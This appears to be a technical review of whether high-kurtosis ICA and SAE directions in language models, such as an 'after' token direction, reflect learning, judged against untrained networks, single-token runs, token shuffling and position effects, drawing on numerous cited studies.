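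They also tried real word vectors, from Pythia's embedding table and from GloVe, an older set built from word co-occurrences. The GloVe vectors differed less from their Gaussian controls than the simulated data did, and passing either set through a random MLP made it easier to represent sparsely. However, the networks in these experiments had no attention, and the word-vector tests used a single random seed and counted each word once, so word frequency played no part. They measured how sparsely an SAE can represent the data, which is related to kurtosis but isn't the same.

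### Is a single word too easy a test?

Single-token features may explain the similar scores, because they are the easiest to score. "Active on the word 'after'" is a short description that a language model can apply almost without error. A random network can therefore get a high average score from such features. Its scores fall at higher entropy, which supports this explanation.

The reply is a stronger defense of SAEs than of kurtosis. SAEs trained on real models also find features that random networks lack, and a better metric could rank those features higher. But ranking directions by excess kurtosis puts the easy cases near the top, as it did with Liu and Han's components.

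An SAE feature that marks the first token of a text does not require a trained network, though one that tracks position smoothly across a whole document may. In models that add position vectors, the first token gets a fixed offset even before training. Pythia encodes position inside attention and adds no such vectors, but the averaging in attention still sets early tokens apart. Some researchers also argue that SAEs find position features only after the network is trained, but they have not backed this with a measurement, and it is probably too strong.

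Chess provides better evidence that training matters. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess is very different from language. In text, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and its rarity corresponds to its meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

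The gap may have a simpler explanation. A fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so it cannot be identified from any single token in a list of moves, and a network that only passes tokens along cannot represent it in a separate direction. The chess result would then match the token entropy result, in that trained networks differ clearly from untrained ones when a feature depends on more than one token.

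### Structure in random transformers

Two studies from 2026 show that untrained transformers have structure that doesn't come from the text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) fed untrained models sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random, which removes both word frequencies and word order. Shuffling the tokens of ordinary text would remove only the word order.

Untrained language models can strongly prefer certain next tokens. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of them. Li and colleagues trace the preference to the MLPs, which push all activations towards a common direction that depends on the random seed, and to attention, which strengthens the effect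 by averaging.

A shift that all tokens share leaves excess kurtosis unchanged, because the formula subtracts the mean, but a shift that varies between tokens changes it. Li and colleagues report that the contraction due to attention differs by position, and they link this to attention sinks in trained models. They also found that biases from initialization persist through training, strongly enough to identify which random seed a model started from. Some directions in a trained network may therefore date from before training. Only the step-0 checkpoint of the same run can reveal them, so it is worth including despite its different scale.

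In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the scale of the random weights matters. They built 156 untrained networks by keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the layers, using weights with standard deviations between 0.005 and 1. For each document, they measured how far its average activation lies from that of the other documents, relative to the spread within the document. They also measured how many dimensions that spread effectively occupies.

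With small weights, most networks moved towards collapse, where the tokens of a document become nearly indistinguishable. With large weights, most moved towards noise, where the documents become indistinguishable and the activations spread over many dimensions. In the later layers, 58 networks fell mainly in the collapse region, 90 in the noise region and only 8 in the region where all eight trained models settled.

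Song and colleagues measured means and covariances, not kurtosis, but collapse would affect kurtosis too. If every token in a document had the same activation, a direction that singles out one of their 96 equally long documents would have an excess kurtosis of about 91. That direction would look like a topic detector, even though the network has learned nothing beyond its embeddings. Kurtosis can't be predicted this way in the noise region, because activations can spread evenly over all dimensions and still have strongly non-Gaussian directions, as the simplex does. One untrained network is therefore a poor baseline, so the control needs several scales and seeds.

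A measurement at a single moment can also mislead. Song and colleagues found that at step 0, before training, the later layers of Pythia-1.4B already lay in the same region as the trained models. The untrained network differed from them in how its activations moved from layer to layer, and this movement changed abruptly between steps 256 and 512 of 143,000 training steps.

### How distributions change during training

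No published study appears to compare excess kurtosis along directions in trained and untrained language models. Several studies track some form of kurtosis over training, but they don't measure it along directions.

The largest change is in kurtosis across the network's coordinates. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) computed the typical size $s_j$ of each coordinate over many tokens, then divided the average $s_j^4$ by the square of the average $s_j^2$. This ratio is 1 if all coordinates are equally large, and it rises when a few dominate. In models with about 130 million parameters, its peak during training was more than 10,000 times its value at initialization. The ratio can only range from 1 to 768 in these models, so this comparison presumably refers to the excess over 1.

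The rise in this kurtosis has little to do with how much a network learns. A layer designed by He and colleagues without the usual normalization steps kept it up to four orders of magnitude lower, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model with this layer predicted text equally well. Elhage and colleagues' results with random rotations support the same conclusion.

Conjecture found that histograms of Pythia's residual stream values change from roughly Gaussian to sharply peaked, with extreme outliers, within the first few thousand training steps. These histograms pool all coordinates, so a few coordinates with unusually large values can give them heavy tails even if each coordinate is Gaussian across tokens.

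Other studies compute kurtosis across the vocabulary. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) converts each MLP unit's output weights into one number per vocabulary entry. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the median kurtosis of these numbers was near zero at initialization and rose sharply early in training. The calculation uses no text, so the word frequencies of a test text cannot produce this rise. The rise is therefore good evidence that training concentrates a unit's output on particular tokens, but it doesn't show how activations are distributed along any direction.

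In *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, Viswanathan and Park (2025) studied the scores that each layer implies for every possible next token. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the cumulants of these scores rose during training and then levelled off. These results also describe a distribution over the vocabulary.

*Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) reports kurtosis before and after training, for attention scores and activations taken together in a small custom network. Its index, which is 1 for Gaussian data, rose from 24–25 to about 33. These values are not reliable evidence, although at face value they suggest that most of the departure from Gaussianity was there before training. With the 300 samples and 10 dimensions listed in the setup, the standard form of the index cannot exceed 299/12, or about 25, however heavy the tails are. The starting values are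 suspiciously close to that limit, and the final value is above it.

The closest experiment to the missing comparison comes from image recognition. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) describes three networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers saved 50 snapshots of the weights during training, projected random image patches onto each first-layer filter, and averaged the excess kurtosis of the projections over the filters. This setting is cleaner than a language model's middle layers because the image patches stay the same throughout training and only the directions defined by the filters change. In a language model, training also changes the activations, so a researcher would have to search for directions again at every checkpoint.

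### The "after" direction against an untrained network

An untrained network shows how much structure comes from the text and architecture without learning. The "after" direction fails this test because its excess kurtosis is 8.2, while a random embedding table reaches about 188 for the same word. Liu and Han's component for "after" has a value of 298, but that isn't enough to show that it was learned. The 188 is for a direction that points straight at the word's vector. ICA could tilt the direction away from the vectors of other common words, which would reduce the background and might raise the kurtosis further. Only fitting ICA to an untrained GPT-2 would show how high it can go.

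Because this direction fails the test, its high kurtosis is not evidence that the network learned anything about "after". Later layers may still have learned during training to use the direction to predict what comes next.

A direction can also pass the comparison with an untrained network without being a learned feature. If training makes a few activation vectors much longer than the rest, typical directions will have high excess kurtosis in the trained network but not in the untrained one. Training caused that difference, but it isn't evidence that any particular direction is a learned feature. Measuring random directions in both networks would reveal the problem. Matching the scale of the weights may not fix it, because very long activations can depend on how training arranged the weights.

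Training can also amplify a word's signal that is already present in the untrained network. Suppose attention in an untrained network dilutes "after" until its offset is 3 noise standard deviations, and training raises this to 10. If the word has a frequency of 0.1%, the excess kurtosis rises from 0.1 to 8.2 and the direction passes. The direction counts as learned because its behavior depends on how training changed the weights, but it responds only to the word "after".

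Features in trained models often depend strongly on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the SAE features that ranked highest in a search for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and text, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their total activity from 30 tokens. In layer 27 of Google's Gemma 3 12B, those 30 tokens accounted for an average of 71% of a feature's activity in one text collection.

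## Can the current token alone explain the direction?

A feature can get most of its activity from a few tokens and still need the right context to become active. To check for this, researchers can remove the context and see whether the direction still stands out. They can use only the token's embedding, run the network on the token alone, or run it on the token plus a few preceding words. Each test includes more of the network's computation than the one before, which makes it harder for a direction to pass.

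### The embedding-only baseline

This baseline uses the text from the main measurement but replaces each activation with the embedding of its token. We then repeat the analysis with the same length normalization, ICA fit and kurtosis formula. No layer has acted on these vectors, so every occurrence of "after" has the same one. If the analysis still finds an "after" direction with similar kurtosis, the layers were not needed to produce it.

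Every occurrence of a token has to contribute its own copy of the token's embedding vector, so that the token makes up the same share of the data as it does in the later layers. In a million tokens of text, a word with a frequency of 0.1% then contributes a thousand copies. Liu and Han instead fitted ICA to the embedding table itself, which has one row per vocabulary entry (50,257 for GPT-2 Small, 256,000 for Gemma 2 2B and 248,320 for Qwen 3.5 2B Base). This suited their purpose of seeing how embeddings organize words, but it means "after" appears exactly as often as every other entry.

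The formula for rare offsets gives a sense of how much this matters with GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Direction | Excess kurtosis, one row per occurrence | Excess kurtosis, one row per entry |
|---|---|---|
| "after", offset 10 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| "after" in a random table, offset 27.7 | 188 | 11 |
| A token seen once in a million, offset 27.7 | 0.6 | 11 |

Someone who compared 8.2 in a later layer with 0.2 in the embeddings would wrongly conclude that the layers had created the "after" direction, when only the way tokens were counted had changed. For rare tokens, the error goes the other way. Under the Zipf law that Davis and Drusvyatskiy used, one row per entry underweights roughly the 6,600 most common entries and overweights the other 43,600 or so. Liu and Han's embedding components therefore can't be compared directly with components from later layers. Examples of these embedding components are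 one for "kick" in Gemma, with an excess kurtosis of 13, and one for "where" in Qwen, with 107.

How vectors are counted also affects the preprocessing, because the mean and the whitening both depend on how often each vector appears. Yokoi (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, points out that most methods for correcting the shape of an embedding space implicitly treat all words as equally frequent. Weighting the whitening by real word frequencies significantly improved performance on language tasks. This shows that the choice of weights matters in practice, although the result doesn't concern kurtosis. Deliberately equalizing token frequencies is a different control, and it has to be applied in the same way to every layer.

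The embedding-only baseline removes everything that context contributes. Liu and Han traced "bank" through a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2 Small's embedding layer, all four occurrences have the same strongest components, including one for banks and mortgages and one for the letter B. By layer 8, the strongest component is related to finance at the first financial "bank" and to water at the first river "bank". No direction in the embeddings can separate these two occurrences, so a direction that does must depend on the layers after the embedding. It doesn't have to depend on training, because attention mixes in context even with random weights.

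The baseline can also lead researchers to wrongly dismiss learned features, because training shapes the embeddings too. In Qwen's embedding table, Liu and Han found a component they labelled "Royal" that is active for both "king" and "queen", and a "Parent" component for "father" and "mother". A random table gives such words unrelated vectors, so training must have brought them together. Re-randomized networks that keep their trained embeddings have the same problem.

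A second run with a random embedding table helps test whether the direction reflects learning. If only the trained table reproduces the direction, it probably reflects learning in the embeddings. If both tables reproduce it, as they would for a direction that isolates the token "after", its kurtosis is not evidence of learning.

### The token on its own

The layers transform a token even without context. For example, an MLP could give "after" and "After" similar activations even if their embeddings differ. To include such effects, we run the trained network on each vocabulary entry by itself and record the activation at the layer we are studying. We then use that activation for every occurrence of the token in the text, as in the embedding-only baseline.

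The token should not come first in the sequence, however. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the first token gets massive activations in nearly all the models they tested, whatever that token is. These activations are nearly constant across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they are hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those of other tokens. The activations for a lone "after" in first position would therefore look much like those for a lone "cat", and the test would wrongly suggest that the "after" direction needs context.

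The usual remedy is to put a beginning-of-sequence marker first and read the activation at the token that follows. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) measured the marker's effect by looking for coordinates whose sign distinguishes the words for a concept, such as animals or emotions, from the rest of the vocabulary. In Gemma 3 4B, they detected all 175 concepts with the marker and only 137 without it.

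In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran single tokens through GPT-2 Small and found that 76% of the features in a public layer 8 SAE activated on at least one of them. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in such SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They argue that this happens because common tokens and short phrases dominate the training data, so an SAE reduces its error most by memorizing them.

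To free the SAE from this job, they added a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary entry. If $f(a)$ is the list of feature coefficients for activation $a$ and $t$ is the current token, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a) + b + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

The table starts from the single-token activations and trains along with the rest of the SAE. It doesn't change the encoder's input, so a feature can still respond to a single token, but learning such a feature helps the SAE less. In these tokenized SAEs, single tokens activated fewer than 5% of the features, and reaching the same reconstruction quality took about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity on a five-point scale rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The samples are small, and Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary.

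The 76% figure counts a feature if any one of about 50,000 tokens activates it, even if the feature also responds to many other things. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies a much stricter definition to SAEs for GPT-2 Small. It requires one word and its variants to dominate the 20 tokens that activate the feature most, and only 1.48% of features qualify. Only causal tests can show whether the model needs such features. Neither figure measures how many features the network learned, because every single-token activation in these studies has passed through trained layers.

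### How a lone token differs from the same token in text

A token by itself is an unusual input, even after a start marker. Nalagatla and colleagues averaged Gemma 3 4B's activations separately over single tokens and over running text. The two averages had opposite signs in 48.5% of coordinates, about as often as two unrelated vectors would, and the single-token offsets were four times larger.

This difference affected their accuracy when they classified documents using concepts read from the signs of centred activations. With a single concept, their accuracy was 5.9 percentage points below an SAE's when they subtracted the single-token average, but only 1.8 points below when they subtracted the running-text average. An average taken from Wikipedia, which shared no text with the test documents, reduced the gap to 1.4 points, so overlap between the texts doesn't explain the improvement.

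For kurtosis, the simplest precaution is to compare single-token activations with one another, since a shift they all share doesn't change it. The shift becomes a problem when a researcher fits ICA to running text and applies the result directly to lone tokens, because it then adds a constant to every score. Length normalization can make the problem worse, since a large shared offset takes up more of each vector's fixed length and shrinks whatever distinguishes "after" from other tokens.

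Some of the difference comes from the words that a word usually appears with. Each attention head weights how much it takes from each earlier token. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each head's attention between every pair of token types. They used these averages, the embeddings and the trained weights to predict how each token's average activation changes from layer to layer. The predictions closely followed the real averages in models from GPT-2 to Qwen 3 14B.

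The average activation at "after" in running text therefore includes a typical mixture of information from the preceding words, which is missing when "after" appears alone. A direction that depends on this mixture could disappear in the single-token test even if it doesn't distinguish one context from another.

Despite this difference, the activation retains some information about the token's identity. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the last activation of a text with the single-token activation of every token in the vocabulary. At every layer, the closest match was the last token itself or a variant differing only in capitalization or spacing more than 20% of the time.

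### How much preceding text does a component need?

Liu and Han measured this with what they call the effective receptive field, the average number of tokens needed to restore a component. They computed it for each ICA component as follows.

1. Find the token occurrence with the largest absolute score and note the sign.
2. Collect all occurrences with the same sign and a score more than half as large. There are typically about 20.
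3. For each one, run the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11.
4. Stop when the component is among the 15 strongest at the final token and has its original sign. If this never happens, record 11.
5. Average the recorded lengths.

Most components in early layers need only the current token, and components that need more context become more common deeper in the network. Components that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers. Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context, but the correlation is moderate and there are many exceptions.

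| Component | Model | Excess kurtosis | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "after" | GPT-2 Small | 298 | 1.0 |
| Scientific citations | GPT-2 Small | 33 | 2.0 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 31 | 3.2 |
| References to a spokesperson | GPT-2 Small | 24 | 5.3 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | GPT-2 Small | 23 | 7.7 |
| "water" or "removed" | GPT-2 Small | 6.7 | 1 |
| Citation markers | Gemma 2 2B | 94 | 7.5 |
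| A memorized string in code | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 184 | 11 or more |

Liu and Han suggest that narrow, recurring triggers produce both high kurtosis and a short receptive field, but they present this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause. The component for memorized code shows that a rare, specific trigger need not be a single token, so high kurtosis alone doesn't establish that a component is token-level.

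The recovery rule is lenient because a component only has to rank in the top 15. In a prompt they wrote to avoid activating the citation component, it scored −2.05 and ranked 14th, compared with scores of −9.5 and −16.0 in the prompts meant to activate it. That weak response would still count as a recovery, so the test may understate how much context a component needs. Dooms and Wilhelm used a stricter rule in a similar test of SAE features, lengthening the text until a feature reached 90% of its maximum activity. Tokenized SAEs had more features that needed at least three tokens than ordinary SAEs did.

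The ranking can also raise the measured receptive field. An embedding depends only on its token, so every embedding component should have a receptive field of exactly 1, but one in Gemma measures 1.7. That component probably ranked outside the top 15 in a few of its examples, each of which then counted as a receptive field of 11.

Shortening the text also changes the token's position. If a component responds to the start of a document, any token will activate it once the earlier text is removed. An effect of position would then look like an effect of the token. Liu and Han found such a component in GPT-2 Small, with an excess kurtosis of 11.

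A more basic weakness is that the test looks only at occurrences where the component is strongly active. Imagine a direction that responds to "after" when it refers to time, as in "after lunch", but not in "named after". If half of all occurrences refer to time and the offset is 10, the excess kurtosis is about 4.5. A lone "after" might activate this direction because time is the usual meaning. The test would then record a receptive field of 1, even though the token alone cannot explain why the direction is inactive in "named after". Researchers should therefore also check occurrences of the same token where the score is low. The many SAE features for "the" in Bricken and colleagues' study show that this matters in practice.

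### Moving the token into other text

A complementary test keeps the token but changes its context. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this test to features that seem to mark reasoning. The researchers took 1,000 passages of reasoning text and 1,000 of ordinary text, then selected the 100 SAE features whose activity differed most between the two. They did this for 22 configurations of model, layer and text collection, covering six models.

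For each feature, the researchers found the tokens that activate it most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the start, spread them through the passage, or used them to replace random words. In other versions, they inserted two-word or three-word sequences, or a token along with the words that often precede it. They then measured how much the feature's activity rose. They called a feature token-driven if the rise was at least 0.8 standard deviations, partially token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5, provided the rise was statistically significant.

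Between 45% and 90% of the features fell into one of these three groups, depending on the configuration. The lowest share came from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems, where 55 of the 100 features did not respond appreciably. These percentages favor the token explanation because they include small effects and use the insertion method that worked best for each feature. Among the three main models, only 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect. Some insertions also brought context along with the token, so a large effect doesn't always mean that the token alone was enough.

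The researchers then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, test 248 of the remaining features. It wrote non-reasoning text intended to activate each feature and paraphrased reasoning passages to try to stop the feature from activating. By the study's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Passing a test that inserts a few tokens is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks something abstract, because the feature may instead respond to a stock phrase such as "Let's break down". The researchers note that reasoning could still be spread over many features.

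This study is a good check on labels, but it doesn't address whether the network learned the features. It includes no untrained network and doesn't measure kurtosis. A feature that responds to the word "wait" is mislabeled if someone calls it a reasoning feature, but training may still have created it.

### Can a token-level direction be learned?

Training can create much structure that depends only on the current token. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their search for concepts in networks with random weights, again giving each network one token at a time. They detected none of the 175 concepts in the untrained Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 in the untrained Mistral 7B. They read only the signs of individual coordinates, so they could have missed a concept that lies along some other direction. The result is probably sound, though, because random vectors for "dog" and "horse" have nothing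 in common. A random network can easily isolate one word, but it needs training to group different words by meaning.

Adler and colleagues found a related effect inside the layers of three Pythia models. Early in training, replacing every attention head with its average behaviour for each pair of token types did not affect how well the models predicted text. At that stage, the models' use of context depended almost entirely on which tokens were present. But those averages describe a network that has already begun to learn, and they predicted average activations better than co-occurrence counts from the text did.

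Liu and Han's audit of GPT-2 Small suggests that high kurtosis can favour the less informative token-level components. Annotators classed 23 of the 50 components as responding mainly to word identity. Nine of these are labelled with a single token, such as "any" or "if", and all nine have an excess kurtosis of at least 80. The other 14 are labelled with several tokens or a category, such as "arrest, conviction" or "seem, appear", and none exceeds 61. However, a second expert narrowed two of the 14 to a single token, so the division isn't perfect. It also doesn't hold in Gemma 2 2B, where a component for "get" has an excess kurtosis of only 4.4 and one for the group "does, is, will" reaches 134.

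## What does shuffling tokens or positions remove?

Running a token on its own removes its context. Shuffling keeps the other words but changes their order, so it tests whether a direction depends on that order. Researchers call several procedures "shuffling", and these remove different things.

### Five ways to shuffle

| Procedure | Token frequency | Topic | Local word order | Link between token and position |
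|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the tokens within each document | Exact | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Permute blocks of tokens within each document | Exact | Kept | Kept inside blocks | Mostly lost |
| Exchange tokens between documents at the same position | Exact | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Draw every token independently from the corpus frequencies | Approximate | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Permute the position indices but leave the text in order | Exact | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |

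Shuffling the tokens within a medical article keeps all its medical words, so a topic direction can survive. To remove the topic as well, we can shuffle tokens across documents at each position, exchanging first tokens with first tokens, second tokens with second tokens, and so on. Every document then becomes a mixture of all the topics. Some word order survives if many documents share the same opening phrase.

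Permuting the position indices changes only the position assigned to each token. In a model that adds position vectors, the token "after" at position 40 might get the vector for position 700. GPT-2 and similar models also have a causal mask, which stops a token from using information from later tokens. The mask still follows the true order, so the network receives conflicting information about position.

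Most of the five procedures break the link between particular tokens and particular positions, and this alone can change the kurtosis a great deal. None of them removes position itself, since every document still has a first token and the network still uses each position vector equally often.

For example, suppose every document has 1,000 tokens and starts with a heading marker that appears nowhere else. Along some direction, the marker and the first position each add an offset of 10 noise standard deviations. In the original text the two always coincide, so 0.1% of tokens have an offset of 20 and the excess kurtosis is about 81. After we permute the tokens within each document, the offsets almost never coincide, and the excess kurtosis falls to about 14. This drop can occur without any learning, so by itself it is not evidence that the network has learned something about word order. Exchanging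 tokens only between the same positions in different documents would leave the excess kurtosis at 81.

### What reordering cannot change

Reordering tokens doesn't change kurtosis at the embedding layer, before the network adds any position vectors. Each token has the same vector wherever it appears, so a reordered text gives the same collection of vectors in a different sequence. The excess kurtosis of a projection in any direction depends only on that collection, as do the mean, the covariance and the quantity that ICA maximizes.

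The "after" direction therefore stays at 8.2 at this layer under every procedure in the table except independent drawing. Independent drawing moves it up or down by about 0.2, because a word with a frequency of 0.1% appears about 1,000 times in a million draws, give or take 32. Any larger change at this layer points to a mistake, such as truncating documents after shuffling instead of before, which alters the set of tokens in the sample.

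The same invariance holds at every layer if the network has no position information and no causal mask. Attention computes the output for token $i$ as a weighted average over all the tokens in the document,

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_i\cdot k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j \exp(q_i\cdot k_j)},$$

where the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are computed from each token's own activation. Both sums run over the whole document, so they don't depend on the order of the terms. If we permute the tokens, each one keeps its old output and takes it to its new place. The other parts of a layer act on each token separately, so they preserve this property, and the next layer starts from the same collection of vectors. By induction, permuting tokens within documents leaves the kurtosis unchanged in every direction at every layer, whether the weights are trained or random. Exchanging tokens between documents is not covered,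 because it changes which terms are in the sums.

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) trained RoBERTa with and without position vectors. RoBERTa predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so it has no causal mask. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, was 4.3 with the vectors and 354 without them.

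A causal mask breaks the invariance even without position vectors. For example, if a layer averages each token with the earlier ones, a document with tokens A and B in that order produces the outputs A and (A + B)/2, while the reverse order produces B and (A + B)/2. The two sets of outputs differ, so their kurtosis can differ too.

For the "after" direction, the difference is probably small in an untrained network with a mask, because the residual stream still carries the token's own vector and an average over many earlier words depends little on their order. In a trained network, the value in later layers has to be measured.

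### What shuffled text still contains

Shuffling the words within a sentence removes their order but preserves which words occur together. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on ordinary text for a range of language tasks. Its average accuracy was 3.3 percentage points below that of a model trained on normal sentences. When they instead drew words independently from the corpus frequencies, accuracy fell by 18 points. Most of what these tasks need therefore seems to come from which words occur together, although the models could also have learned word order during fine-tuning.

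Some information about word order also survives shuffling. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on these models' activations to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. Accuracy was about 81% for the ordinary model, 65% to 72% for the model trained on shuffled sentences, and close to chance for a model without position vectors.

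They found three ways in which order had leaked through:

- Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together.
- In a short sentence, neighbouring words often end up next to each other again by chance.
- Sentence length is related to word choice, so even a thorough shuffle leaves some connection between a word and its likely position.

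All three are easier to avoid in a kurtosis study, which can permute tokens instead of words and use long documents of equal length. A random permutation of $n$ tokens has a $1/n$ chance of leaving a given pair of neighbours adjacent and in the same order. That chance is one in ten for a ten-token sentence, but one in 1,024 for a 1,024-token document, the length Liu and Han used.

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) measured how much different kinds of order help prediction. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia text, altering 512 tokens of earlier context differently for each model. They calculated how much of the benefit of that extra context each alteration removed.

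| Change to the earlier text | Benefit lost over the next 256 tokens | Benefit lost over the 256 after that |
|---|---|---|
| Permute all words | 41% | 84% |
| Permute groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Permute words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Permute sentences | 17% | 14% |

Block size matters in block shuffling because keeping words near their old neighbours preserves much of the benefit. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) cut texts of 1,024 tokens into blocks, shuffled the blocks, and compared the result with the original using BLEU, a score for shared short word sequences that is 1 for identical texts. The score was 0.86 with blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 with blocks of four, and 0.03 when they shuffled single tokens.

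Block shuffling can therefore roughly measure how much context a direction depends on. If a component depends on five consecutive tokens, those five fall within a single block of 16 about 75% of the time and never within a block of four. Liu and Han's component for references to a spokesperson, which depends on 5.3 tokens on average, should mostly survive shuffling with blocks of 16 and disappear with blocks of four. A component for a single word should be nearly unaffected by either.

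Kurtosis is a poor measure of the result because it can rise when shuffling destroys a feature. Suppose a phrase detector is active on 1% of tokens, and shuffling leaves only a tenth of those activations. The excess kurtosis falls from 23.5 to 8.2 if the offset is 10, but rises from 74 to 188 if the offset is 27.7, because the remaining activations are rarer and still far from the noise. Anyone who runs this control should therefore also report how often the direction is active.

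### Shuffled text in trained networks

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues ran the closest recent test on individual features, in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). They looked for MLP units and SAE features that respond mainly to one language, in Llama and Gemma models. They then shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the search. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the sets found before and after shuffling was often above 0.7, where 1 means identical. SAE features were less stable for several languages written in the Latin alphabet. Shuffling hardly changed how often the selected features were active.

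This is indirect evidence about kurtosis, since a stable activation rate suggests stable kurtosis for an on-off feature. But a feature that detects Thai text depends only on the Thai characters, so it is an easy case for this control.

The same study also shows that a learned direction can survive shuffling. When Verma and colleagues switched off the MLP units that the search had found in both ordered and shuffled Hindi, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B on Hindi text rose to 2.79 times its normal value. Switching off randomly chosen units raised it to only 1.06 times. The model therefore relies on units that don't depend on word order. The learned direction that groups "king" with "queen" would also survive shuffling, because it doesn't depend on word order either.

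Two studies tested how shuffling affects a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of activations locally. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a text raises it, but Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that shuffling lowers it.

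Viswanathan and colleagues pooled activations from all the tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues pooled only those from the last token of each of thousands of 20-token sequences. The two groups also shuffled differently. Cheng and colleagues permuted tokens across the whole corpus, which removed topics as well as word order. Kurtosis could easily show a similar reversal, so a shuffling result means little unless the researcher reports which tokens were pooled and where the shuffle could move tokens.

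### Position can produce extremes by itself

Since position survives all five procedures, a direction that responds to position will look the same before and after shuffling. Luo and colleagues found an example in BERT and RoBERTa. Coordinate 557 of 768 had the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT's activations, and coordinate 588 always had the largest in RoBERTa's. These coordinates also stood out in the models' position vectors. When Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa without position vectors, no coordinate dominated in this way.

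They conclude that the outliers are tied directly to position. The experiment supports this, but the model without position vectors was a far worse language model, so it could lack outliers because it learned much less. The finding also concerns values that are extreme compared with other coordinates, and a coordinate that is equally large for every token adds nothing to excess kurtosis across tokens.

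Massive activations are a more serious problem for kurtosis across tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) finds them in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops. Sun and colleagues trace the effect at the first token to the causal mask, which lets that token attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text and pushes it in the same direction.

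If the first token in a 1,024-token document has an offset far larger than all other variation along a direction, the excess kurtosis along that direction is about 1,019. Shuffling the document puts a different token first, but that token gets the same massive activation, so the kurtosis doesn't change. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that a randomly initialized copy of a model had no massive activation, so training produced the extreme value, even though it only marks the start of the text. A researcher who relied on shuffling alone would wrongly attribute it to the input.

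A search for high kurtosis will miss smoother position features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the most frequently active features in SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. One becomes more active later in the text and is on for about 40% of tokens. Another becomes more active towards the beginning and is on for about 35%. A third has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token and mostly much smaller values elsewhere. Only the third is likely to have high kurtosis. A direction that rises steadily with position takes all its values equally often, which gives an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

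Shuffling tokens affects position within a sentence or paragraph differently from position in the whole text, because the text itself determines where sentences and paragraphs begin. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, projected Gemma 2 2B's activations onto the directions of its most frequently active SAE features. Some projections tracked distance from the start of the text, and others tracked distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. Adding extra line breaks did not affect the paragraph features, which suggests they follow real paragraphs and not just the formatting. Permuting tokens leaves the start of the text where it was but scatters the full stops, so it changes what the sentence features respond to.

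### Scrambled text is still input to a trained network

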